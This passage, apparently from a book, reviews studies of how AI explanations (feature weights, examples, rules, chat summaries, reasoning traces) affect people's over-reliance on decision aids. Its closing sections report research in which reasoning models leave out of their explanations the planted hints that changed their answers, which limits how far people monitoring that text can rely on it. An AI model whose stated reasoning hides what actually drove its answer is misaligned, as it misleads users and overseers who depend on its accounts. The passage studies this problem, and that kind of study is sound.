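Feature attribution is the usual value-based explanation for such programs. It gives each input, or feature, a number for how far and in which direction it moved the prediction. These numbers serve the same purpose as contribution differences in a weighted sum, but a separate method has to estimate them.

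One widely used method, LIME, makes small changes to the case, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights in that sum are the explanation. They describe the classifier only near that case, and only as well as the sum fits the classifier's predictions there.

Another method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. It adds the features one at a time, measures how much each changes the prediction, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order. Suppose a program predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. It predicts a 30% chance with no information about the person, 50% with education alone, 40% with working hours alone, and 80% with both.

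| Order | Education adds | Working hours add |
|---|---|---|
| Education first | 20 points | 30 points |
| Working hours first | 40 points | 10 points |
| Average | 30 points | 20 points |

The averages add up to 50 points, the full difference between 30% and 80%, but they don't show the interaction between the two features. The features would add 20 and 10 points on their own, and the other 20 come from combining a good education with long hours. SHAP divides those 20 points equally between the features, so the reader sees two bars and can't tell that each feature would add less without the other.

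Even an exact attribution describes only how the classifier reached its answer, not how the decision ought to be made. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) uses this distinction to explain why people struggle to use attributions to find errors. A long bar for age, for example, means that the classifier relied heavily on age, but the reader needs other knowledge to judge whether that was sensible.

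### Factor weights against similar cases

Chen and colleagues compared factor weights with examples in two tasks. Thirteen people judged from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000, and another 13 read online biographies and chose each subject's profession from five options. Each person answered 16 cases alone and later answered them again with a classifier's prediction, which was right on ten. For half the cases they saw factor weights from LIME, as bars or as coloured words. For the other half they saw the two most similar cases from the classifier's training data, with the prediction and the true answer for each.

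| Correct answers | Alone | With factor weights | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Professions | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

The classifier alone scored 62.5% on these cases, so only the people given examples did clearly better than both the classifier and their own unaided performance. The counts below, totalled from the published breakdown of decisions, show where the difference came from.

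| Correct answers, both tasks together | Alone | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Factor weights, prediction right (130 decisions) | 95 | 114 |
| Factor weights, prediction wrong (78 decisions) | 31 | 16 |
| Similar cases, prediction right (130 decisions) | 88 | 114 |
| Similar cases, prediction wrong (78 decisions) | 38 | 34 |

People reached the same score on right predictions whether they saw examples or factor weights. On wrong predictions, they lost most of that gain with factor weights but very little with examples. In the vehicle experiments, fuller explanations had mainly helped people accept right advice, so this is a rare case in which the choice of explanation greatly affected how people handled wrong advice.

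Participants thought aloud as they worked, which gives some idea of why. Coloured words drew attention away from the biography, and one person complained that the colouring made them "think less". People who had little sense of the answer tended to defer to the classifier if the weights looked plausible. In the biography task, people gave up a correct answer for a wrong prediction ten times, even though they had objected to the explanation in four of those cases.

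The examples sometimes warned people more directly, by showing that the classifier had been wrong about both similar cases. This happened on 23 of the 78 wrong predictions, and people answered 20 of those 23 correctly, compared with only 14 of the other 55. It never happened on a right prediction, so in this sample it was always correct to reject the prediction after such a warning.

Part of the benefit therefore came from new information, since the true answers for similar cases are evidence about the case being judged, while factor weights give no information about the true answers. But copying the nearest case's true answer would have scored only 63% on income and 60% on professions, so people must have combined the examples with their own judgement.

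The study had no group that saw predictions without explanations. People shown factor weights did worse when the prediction was wrong than they had done alone, but a prediction without an explanation might have misled them just as often. Most of the 26 participants had experience with machine learning, and thinking aloud probably made them look at the explanations more closely than usual. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier study by Wang and Yin in which examples did worse than factor weights, so it is not settled which works better.

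### Inductive, abductive and deductive explanations

Explanations can also be sorted by the kind of reasoning the reader must do. *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023) does this for stock trading. The study's aid predicted whether a share price would rise or fall over the next week. One of its inputs was an index from 0 to 100, on which a value above 70 suggests that buyers have pushed the price too high.

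| Style | How the reader reasons | What the reader might see if the index is 78 |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive | From particular cases to a general pattern | Three past days with similar readings, and the aid's prediction for each |
| Abductive | From incomplete clues to the likeliest explanation | A table in which the cell for the index is dark blue, because it pushed strongly towards a fall |
| Deductive | From a general rule to this case | A rule that the price will fall if the index is above 70 and news sentiment is low |

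The abductive display is value-based because it shows each feature's SHAP value as a colour. The deductive display is logic-based. It also has a column showing how much precision the rule would lose without each condition, so a reader could see which condition mattered most.

The 184 participants had little or no trading experience. Each made four decisions to buy or sell and earned £0.50 for every correct one. They always saw the aid's confidence in its prediction, which was 12–55% in the low-confidence cases and 75–90% in the high-confidence ones.

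| Correct decisions | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 52% | about 37% |
| Inductive | about 48% | 43% |
| Abductive | about 38% | 53% |
| Deductive | about 41% | 51% |

*The figures marked "about" are estimates worked out from the published regression results, and could be off by two or three points.*

Cau and colleagues conclude that factor weights and rules suit a confident aid, and that an unconfident one should give no explanation. They suggest that examples did badly because reading three more rows of indicators takes about as much effort as analysing the chart, whereas weights and rules point to the part of the data that matters.

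The results offer little support for this advice. Guessing would get half the decisions right, so the best displays only raised accuracy to about chance. Each combination of style and confidence had about 92 decisions, and on a simple test the gap between 53% and 43% would not be significant (p ≈ 0.2). The significant results instead concern whether the change from low to high confidence differed from the change without explanations.

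The favoured displays also did not help people tell right advice from wrong. With rules and high confidence, participants accepted 54.9% of right predictions, and their overall accuracy implies that they accepted about 54% of wrong ones. The stated confidence did not help, because the researchers had chosen the cases so that the aid was right half the time at both confidence levels. When participants ranked the parts of the screen by how much each had helped, they put the explanation last or below the charts and the prediction.

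*Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions Under Different Levels of Uncertainty*, also from 2023, describes two larger experiments by the same group, Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues. In one, 659 people recognised handwritten digits, and in the other, 665 judged whether a review was positive or negative. Each person saw one style of explanation or none. In both tasks, inductive explanations were the most persuasive and led people to over-rely on the aid, including when it was wrong. The effects of the other two styles varied with the task and with how uncertain the aid was.

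Examples reduced errors in tasks involving incomes and professions, increased over-reliance in tasks involving digits and reviews, and did not help with share prices. A designer therefore cannot predict from these studies how people will respond to a display just by knowing whether it uses examples, rules or weights.

### When checking costs less than doing the task

Such mixed results may depend on effort rather than the format of the explanation. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people decide how carefully to check advice by weighing the effort against the benefit of a right answer. An explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking the advice much easier than doing the task.

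In many earlier experiments, explanations did not make the aid's answers easier to check. In some, people answered questions about a passage of text and saw the aid's answer explained in a few sentences. Reading and judging those sentences took about as much effort as answering the question. In others, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal and saw estimates for each ingredient, which were no easier to check than the total.

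Vasconcelos and colleagues put the argument in words, but it is easier to apply in symbols. Let *e* be the chance that the advice is wrong, *L* the loss from accepting wrong advice, *t* the effort of doing the task alone, and *c* the effort of checking the advice with the explanation. Accepting the advice unseen costs *eL* on average. If the explanation reveals every error, it will reduce over-reliance only when

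*c* < *eL* < *t*

If *t* is below *eL*, the person finds it worthwhile to do the task herself, and the explanation can only save her time. If *c* is above *eL*, she won't use the explanation.

To test the idea, the researchers asked online participants which of four exits led out of a maze. An aid suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which crossed a wall when the suggestion was wrong. In small and medium mazes, the path made no clear difference to over-reliance. In the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

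The researchers then changed the other terms in the comparison. When they replaced the highlighted path with written directions such as "left, up, right", people had to trace the route themselves, and over-reliance was no lower than without an explanation. When they coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from one cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance, as expected when *L* is larger.

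In the last of the five studies, participants could give up part of their pay to get an explanation. Out of 100 credits, they gave up about 17 more for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. This supports the claim that people notice how much effort an explanation saves.

In the maze, people can prove the advice right or wrong by tracing the path to see if it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. Few real decisions allow such a check. A doctor, for example, cannot trace a path from a patient's symptoms to the correct dose. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that contrasting examples and SHAP factor weights do not necessarily let people determine whether a prediction is true.

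The condition for checking therefore needs one more term. If *d* is the share of errors that an explanation reveals, using it is worthwhile only when

*c* < *d* × *eL*

Suppose an aid is wrong one time in five and each mistake costs 50 cents, so accepting its advice without checking costs 10 cents on average. If checking an explanation takes effort worth four cents, it is worthwhile when the explanation reveals every error. If the explanation reveals only three errors in ten, checking saves just three cents on average, and a sensible person skips it.

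### Predictions for rules, weights and examples

A rule with one or two conditions is easy to check, but whether the check reveals an error depends on where the error is. A user can catch a wrong temperature by comparing the rule with a thermometer, but to catch a wrong cut-off she needs to know the correct one, and *d* is close to zero for a layperson. All the errors in the insulin experiment came from wrong cut-offs, so the account correctly predicts that rules would not reduce over-reliance.

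Factor weights are quick to read, but few people know how much each factor should count in a particular case. People can therefore spot an error only when a weight is clearly absurd, so the account predicts little benefit from showing weights. The income and biography results fit this, since people shown factor weights corrected only 16 of 78 wrong predictions.

For examples, the prediction depends on what the example shows. Comparing two short profiles is easy and comparing rows of market indicators is not, so *c* varies. The larger difference is in *d*:

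| Experiment | What the examples showed | Did they reduce over-reliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin doses | Earlier advice that had proved correct | No; people followed the advice more |
| Share prices | The aid's predictions for similar days | No sign of it |
| Incomes and professions | The aid's predictions and the true answers, including its mistakes | Apparently, compared with factor weights |

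Nobody could learn from the insulin examples that the aid made mistakes, because both showed a case in which the corresponding advice was right. The share-price examples showed that the aid treated similar days alike, which a consistently mistaken aid would also do. Only the income and biography examples included the aid's mistakes. This pattern fits the account well, but the explanation was devised after the results were known. An experiment could test it by showing the same examples with and without the true answers.

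Other results fit the account less well. The fuller display in the 2024 vehicle experiment made errors easier to check, but people rejected only slightly more of the wrong advice. Perhaps those who were willing to check did so with either display.

The account also does not easily explain how explanations can do harm. Someone who finds an explanation too much trouble can ignore it, and should then be no worse off than with the advice alone. But in the insulin experiment, people followed the advice more often when it came with an explanation, and inductive explanations of digits and reviews increased over-reliance.

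To cover these cases, we can add that people weigh their own estimate of *e*, which an explanation can change. If every example shows the aid succeeding, the user will reasonably conclude that it seldom fails, and she will check less. The same explanation could then make checking easier and also make it seem unnecessary. An explanation doesn't always have this effect, since the written directions in the maze did not increase over-reliance.

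This suggests that designers should ask how an explanation would help an operator notice wrong advice. A rule is useful if the operator can check its conditions and knows its limits. Factor weights are useful if they appear beside the data and the operator has the expertise to judge them. Examples are useful if they include cases the aid got wrong.

### Asking for an answer before showing the advice

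Apart from the vehicle study, the experiments above date from 2021 to 2023. Their aids ran on fixed rules or fairly small learned models, and none produced explanations in free prose. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, March 2026) kept this older kind of aid but changed the timing of its advice. Its 298 participants imagined working in a student support office and judged from grades, exam results and family background whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out.

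Half the participants saw the aid's prediction right away. The others answered first, then saw the prediction and could change their answers. In each half, some also saw an explanation that listed and highlighted the three factors that most supported the prediction. The aid was right about 11 of the 15 students.

Spillner and colleagues found that the odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high among people who answered before seeing the aid's advice (p = 0.001). An earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues had found the opposite, that this workflow reduced over-reliance. Answering first should protect people from wrong advice, because they have already done the task and can compare their own answer with the aid's.

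They suggest that people who had already spent time on a student were more open to the aid's suggestion afterwards. Alternatively, answering first may have shown some people how unsure they were. The result comes from only four wrong predictions, the same four for everyone, and participants earned nothing extra for being right. The result still gives good reason to doubt that asking for a first answer always helps, but not to conclude that it generally does harm.

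The explanations had no significant effect on over-reliance in either workflow. This is the expected result if over-reliance depends on how much effort it takes to check a prediction, because the explanations listed only factors in favour of the prediction. To find factors against it, users still had to go back to the full table of data.

They did affect trust, and the direction depended on the workflow.

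| Average trust (1 to 5) | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction shown at once | 3.25 | 3.09 |
| Own answer first | 3.20 | 3.34 |

The differences were small, but the interaction was significant (p < 0.01). Researchers who tested only one of the workflows could have concluded either that explanations raise trust or that they lower it, depending on which workflow they used. Spillner and colleagues think this may be one reason earlier studies disagree.

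Participants' stated trust in the aid was also only weakly correlated (0.25) with how often they agreed with it, and accounted for about 6% of the variation in agreement. Participants who thought they knew more about university life reported more trust in the aid but did not rely on it any differently.

Agreement is also an imperfect measure of the aid's influence, because a person can reach the same prediction independently. In the group that answered first, people were right 67% of the time before seeing any advice, so they often agreed with the aid already. When they disagreed, they switched to its answer only 35% of the time. Asking for a first answer may change how people treat the advice. Nguyen and colleagues also collected first answers in their drone-intrusion study, so their reliance figures may not apply to operators who see a verdict as soon as an alert appears.

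## Explanations written by language models

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has learned from huge amounts of text to continue text that a user gives it. It can put another program's verdict into words or explain its own answer, and in both cases its sentences look like a logic-based explanation. Nguyen and colleagues tested the use of a language model to explain another program's verdicts in their drone-intrusion experiment of August 2026, in which one group of participants could question the model about the aid's verdicts.

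### A chat and a dashboard for the same alerts

The 57 participants, split into three groups of 19, all had some experience with AI or machine learning. Nguyen and colleagues call them operators but don't mention requiring experience flying drones or investigating cyberattacks. The participants reviewed alerts after the event, so they didn't have to protect an aircraft while they worked.

The control group saw only the verdict. The dashboard group also had four tools. The first plotted how the probability of an attack changes with a given input, and the second showed each input's SHAP contribution to the verdict. The third listed the smallest changes to the data that would have produced a different verdict. The fourth let the user alter an input and see how the verdict and its confidence changed.

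The chat group used the same four tools by typing questions. A language model, Llama 3.1, matched each question to a tool, ran the tool and summarised the result in prose. It also suggested questions to ask.

| Average | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the aid | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Switching to the aid's answer after disagreeing | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
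| Relative self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The chat group rated the explanations slightly more useful than the dashboard group did (4.10 against 3.90). The two groups' ratings of understanding (3.78 against 3.68) and trust (4.23 against 4.20) were almost the same. A designer who had only the questionnaire results would probably choose the chat.

The chat group's own judgement added almost nothing to the 0.70 they would have scored by accepting all 20 verdicts. Agreement with the aid exceeded accuracy by 0.18 for the chat group and 0.12 for the other two groups. This gap comes entirely from the six alerts where the aid was wrong, because agreeing with it on the other 14 meant being right. On those six alerts, the share of answers that followed the aid therefore exceeded the share that were correct by about 60 percentage points with the chat and 40 with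 the dashboard or the verdict alone. By this measure, the dashboard did no harm on those alerts compared with the verdict alone. Its relative self-reliance looks worse because that measure covers only the cases in which people's initial answers were right.

However, the evidence that the chat did worse than the dashboard is weak. Nguyen and colleagues tested only whether the three groups differed overall. With 19 people in each group, a simple test of the difference in self-reliance (0.29 versus 0.11) gives p ≈ 0.15. The published test statistics for agreement and both relative measures are also several times larger than these averages and their spreads would normally produce with 57 people, so the analysis may have counted each person more than once.

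The two interfaces also differed in more than format. Both used the same tools, but the dashboard showed raw telemetry and packet logs, according to Nguyen and colleagues, and left users to interpret the charts. The chat picked a tool for each question, interpreted the output and suggested the next question. Users who followed its suggestions might have seen less of the evidence, and in already interpreted form. The lower self-reliance could come from the prose, the selection of evidence or the suggested questions. Mistakes in the summaries are another possible cause, since the faithfulness test covered the SHAP rankings but not the sentences Llama wrote about them. Printing the same sentences under the dashboard's charts would have helped separate these causes.

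### The same scores as pictures or as sentences

*Visual or Textual* (Ul Ain, Chatti and colleagues, 2026) came closer to changing only the presentation. Its system, CourseMapper, recommends videos and articles to students based on concepts they have marked as not understood. Each of the 54 participants used two versions of the system's explanations. The visual version used colour bands, bar charts and a word cloud to show how closely a video matched each concept. The textual version put the same similarity scores into fixed sentence templates, without using a language model.

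| Average rating | Textual | Visual | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 3.98 | 0.378 |
| Transparency (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 3.94 | 0.426 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.28 | 5.64 | 0.007 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 4.21 | 0.014 |

People trusted the system more when they saw pictures instead of text, although the content was nearly the same and they did not feel that they understood the system significantly better. Trust can therefore rise without any new information about the recommendation. However, the visual version displayed an overall similarity score immediately, while the textual version hid its scores behind a button, so people may have preferred the visual version partly because it required fewer clicks.

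Both versions were value-based, since they explained a recommendation by its similarity scores. The study therefore compares visual with textual explanations and does not compare value-based with logic-based ones. Ul Ain and colleagues also claim that the visual version produced more "appropriate trust", but they measured trust only by questionnaire and did not test whether participants could reject poor recommendations. They cite an earlier study in which lay users preferred visual explanations but performed better with textual ones, so users' preference for a format is poor evidence that it helps them perform better.

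### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Language models usually add supporting details to their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how these details affect people's reliance on the answers. They gave 308 people eight yes-or-no or either-or factual questions, with answers from a fictional system named Theta. Each answer came with an explanation of up to 180 words, three links to sources, both, or neither. Half the answers were wrong.

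| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 52% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers. Sources increased acceptance of correct answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, and few displays in earlier experiments had both effects. People accepted many wrong answers partly because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study could answer, and the wrong answer often sounded more plausible than the correct one.

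The best combination depends on how often the system is right. If these rates stayed the same, people would make more correct decisions with sources alone when the system was right less than about 57% of the time, and with sources plus an explanation when it was right more often than that. If the system was right 90% of the time, 74% of decisions would be correct with both and 69% with sources alone, even though people given both would accept more of the system's errors.

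Of the 308 participants, 189 clicked on none of the links. When the answer they were shown was wrong, participants who clicked were correct 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may simply have been more careful. The links were also real and mostly accurate. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites another experiment in which citations raised trust even when they gave the answer little support.

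Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones (p = 0.002). The contradictions were unplanned and occurred on only three questions, so the questions may account for some of the difference.

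### Showing the model's reasoning

Since 2024, several AI companies have offered reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. A user may see these steps in full, in a summary or not at all. A full trace can include false starts, self-corrections and calculations, so it looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, as MYCIN's trace was.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether explanations written by language models help people who cannot solve the problem themselves. High-school graduates, divided into five groups of 25, judged whether answers to problems from India's engineering entrance exam were right. Each person saw four right and four wrong answers and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

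| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, seeing a model's full reasoning raised people's acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. People who saw it judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same as people who saw arguments for and against. "False trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest (47.3%) in the group with no explanation. These figures don't support the abstract's conclusion that reasoning traces increase acceptance whether the answer is right or wrong, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell the difference.

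Only the argument for the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers, and only by about four points. Arguments on both sides reduced it by about seven, which fits Alshehri and colleagues' result with counterfactuals. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.3 on a simple test). The rise in acceptance of right answers with the full reasoning is better supported (p ≈ 0.03), although this test ignores that each person made several judgements.

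Participants also rated whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They rated the argument for the answer as helpful 83% of the time and the full reasoning 56.5% of the time. But a different model had written the argument afterward, so it could not have recorded how the first model reached its answer. Such ratings measure how clear the text is, and people seem unable to tell from the text alone whether it records how a model reached its answer or only justifies that answer. In the think-aloud study before their experiment, Kim and colleagues likewise found that nine of 16 participants thought ChatGPT's explanations were at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers.

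The layout of the reasoning may not matter much when the answers are easy to check. *ReTrace* (2025) compared a raw reasoning trace with two interactive diagrams of it. People judged 17 of 18 answers correctly with the raw text, and 16 and 17 with the diagrams, so the diagrams could hardly have improved accuracy.

### When the person knows something the model doesn't

NASA's 2014 study suggested that giving reasons might make pilots more inclined to follow a planner that lacked information they had, but 12 pilots were too few to establish this. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) examined much the same question with 752 people.

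Participants acted as hiring managers and predicted whether a firm would hire each candidate. They studied ten past decisions, made their own prediction, saw one from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and then gave a final answer. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the model saw scores for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a score for personality fit, which had the largest weight in the formula that decided the outcomes. The researchers told them the model lacked this score.

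One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. The others saw its reasoning, either one line of argument or three that reached the same conclusion.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement, person knows more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra score | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

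All three groups agreed with the model less when they had information it lacked, so they understood its limitation. Agreement fell less in the two groups that saw reasoning, and these groups gained less from the extra score (p = 0.042 for brief reasoning and p = 0.002 for extensive). This suggests that reasons can make people more likely to follow advice that leaves something out, and the evidence is much stronger than the 2014 study could provide. The effect also appeared in people who had already committed to their own answer.

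The shortfall of two or three points is small, and some of it may come from the first phase, where people who saw reasoning did slightly better and so had less room to improve. Chen, Gao and Liang report agreement without separating right recommendations from wrong ones. Feedback between rounds would have shown participants how much the missing score mattered, but they received none.

Shortening the reasoning did not solve the problem. Neither version could have mentioned personality fit, so participants had to remember it while reading an argument about something else.

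### Which mistakes readers notice

An omission of this kind is also the hardest error to spot in the text itself. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture and a short description of a moral situation, with an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable and an explanation for it. The researchers had edited some of the explanations to leave out a key step, add a contradiction or invent a detail. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error.

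| Explanation | People who reported an error | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences and an invented detail by looking at the picture, but to find a missing step they have to think of it themselves. Anyone in the vehicle task who had to notice that a storm was missing from the aid's graph faced the same difficulty. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common of the three errors in unedited explanations from six AI models.

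They argue that people's trust has little to do with how closely they examine the reasoning, because people who agreed with the verdict and trusted the system were less likely to report an error. But the causation could run the other way, since noticing an error is a good reason to trust the system less. Average trust did fall by about a point when the explanation contained a contradiction or made-up information.

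Confident wording, such as "it is evident that", lowered the odds that people reported an error by about 40% compared with neutral wording. It had no clear effect on agreement or trust, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the difference. The estimate appears to include explanations without planted errors, so a confident tone may have made people less willing to complain rather than worse at spotting mistakes.

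### Why the text may not be faithful

A language model generates text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it. Reasoning written before the answer can therefore affect it. But the answer can also depend directly on something in the question that doesn't appear in the reasoning.

Researchers test whether a model's explanations are faithful by planting a hint. For example, a model might answer B to a multiple-choice chemistry question, then switch to C when the researchers ask again and add that a professor thinks the answer is C. The remark evidently changed the answer, so a faithful explanation would mention it. An explanation that gave only chemical reasons for C would be unfaithful, even if those reasons were true.

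*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by the AI company Anthropic, used six kinds of hint to test whether models mention a hint that changed their answer. Anthropic's own model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than faithful ones, so length and detail do not indicate that an explanation is faithful.

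In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download. The rate at which they admitted the hint's influence ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. When the hint was a suggestion from someone else, the rate across models was 53.9%. The exact figures depend on how researchers decide whether a text admits the influence. Three methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

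What the user sees may be less complete still. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for words related to the hint in the model's long working text and in the final answer that the user reads. In 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that the hint had suggested, the words appeared in these places:

| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
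| Working text and final answer | 32.4% |
| Working text only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A person who read only the final answer would have found a sign of the hint in about a third of the cases, compared with almost nine tenths for someone who read the working text. The search was crude, because words such as "pattern" and "source" can appear in a long text for other reasons. Some of the answers may also have been mistakes the model would have made without a hint. Still, the gap is a reason to be wary of short summaries, which are what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users, according to Palod and colleagues.

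One explanation, which Young offers as a hypothesis, is that training that rewards a model only for its final answers does not directly favour an accurate account of how the model reached them.

A full rule trace, like MYCIN's, includes every rule that affected the conclusion. If a factor were missing from a weighted sum, the listed factors would not add up to the total. Neither kind of explanation therefore needs a separate test for missing factors. A language model's prose explanation cannot be checked against its answer in this way, so a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether something is missing.

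Designers can restore part of this guarantee. Young describes a method, Faithful CoT, in which a language model translates the question into a short computer program, which ordinary software then runs to get the answer. The program is a true account of the calculation, although the translation may still be wrong for reasons that the program doesn't show. The method also works only for questions that can be expressed as a program. Similarly, a diversion planner could calculate the ranking itself and use a language model only to describe it. Software could then check every number in the description against the calculation.

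### Checking claims that may not be the cause

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Baker and colleagues, as summarised by Young, argue that a model's reasoning text can be very informative for people who monitor it even if it does not exactly match the computation. If a decision aid warns a pilot of a strong crosswind, she can check the weather broadcast, and what she learns matters whether or not the crosswind led to the recommendation.

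The explanation about Brazil is an example. Kim and colleagues obtained it by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct, so it was written to justify that answer, but it contained two population figures that were enough to refute the answer. The faulty insulin rule, by contrast, was a faithful explanation that laypeople could hardly check.

This defence works only for claims that appear in the text and that somebody checks, so it does not help with a factor the text leaves out. Suppose a dispatcher types "I'm leaning towards Denver" and asks a language model to recommend an airport. It recommends Denver, citing the long runway and the short flight. She checks both facts, and they are correct. But if the model would have recommended Cheyenne without her remark, the explanation has left out the remark's influence, and she may mistake her own opinion for an independent second one.

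She could find this out by asking again in a new conversation, without the remark. One repetition would not be enough, because the answer might vary by chance, but several that all favoured Cheyenne would be. This test is like moving a slider on NASA's planner or changing an input on the drone dashboard, and it works whether or not the explanation is faithful. But she would first have to suspect that the remark mattered, and the test takes time that a dispatcher with a sick passenger in the air may not have.
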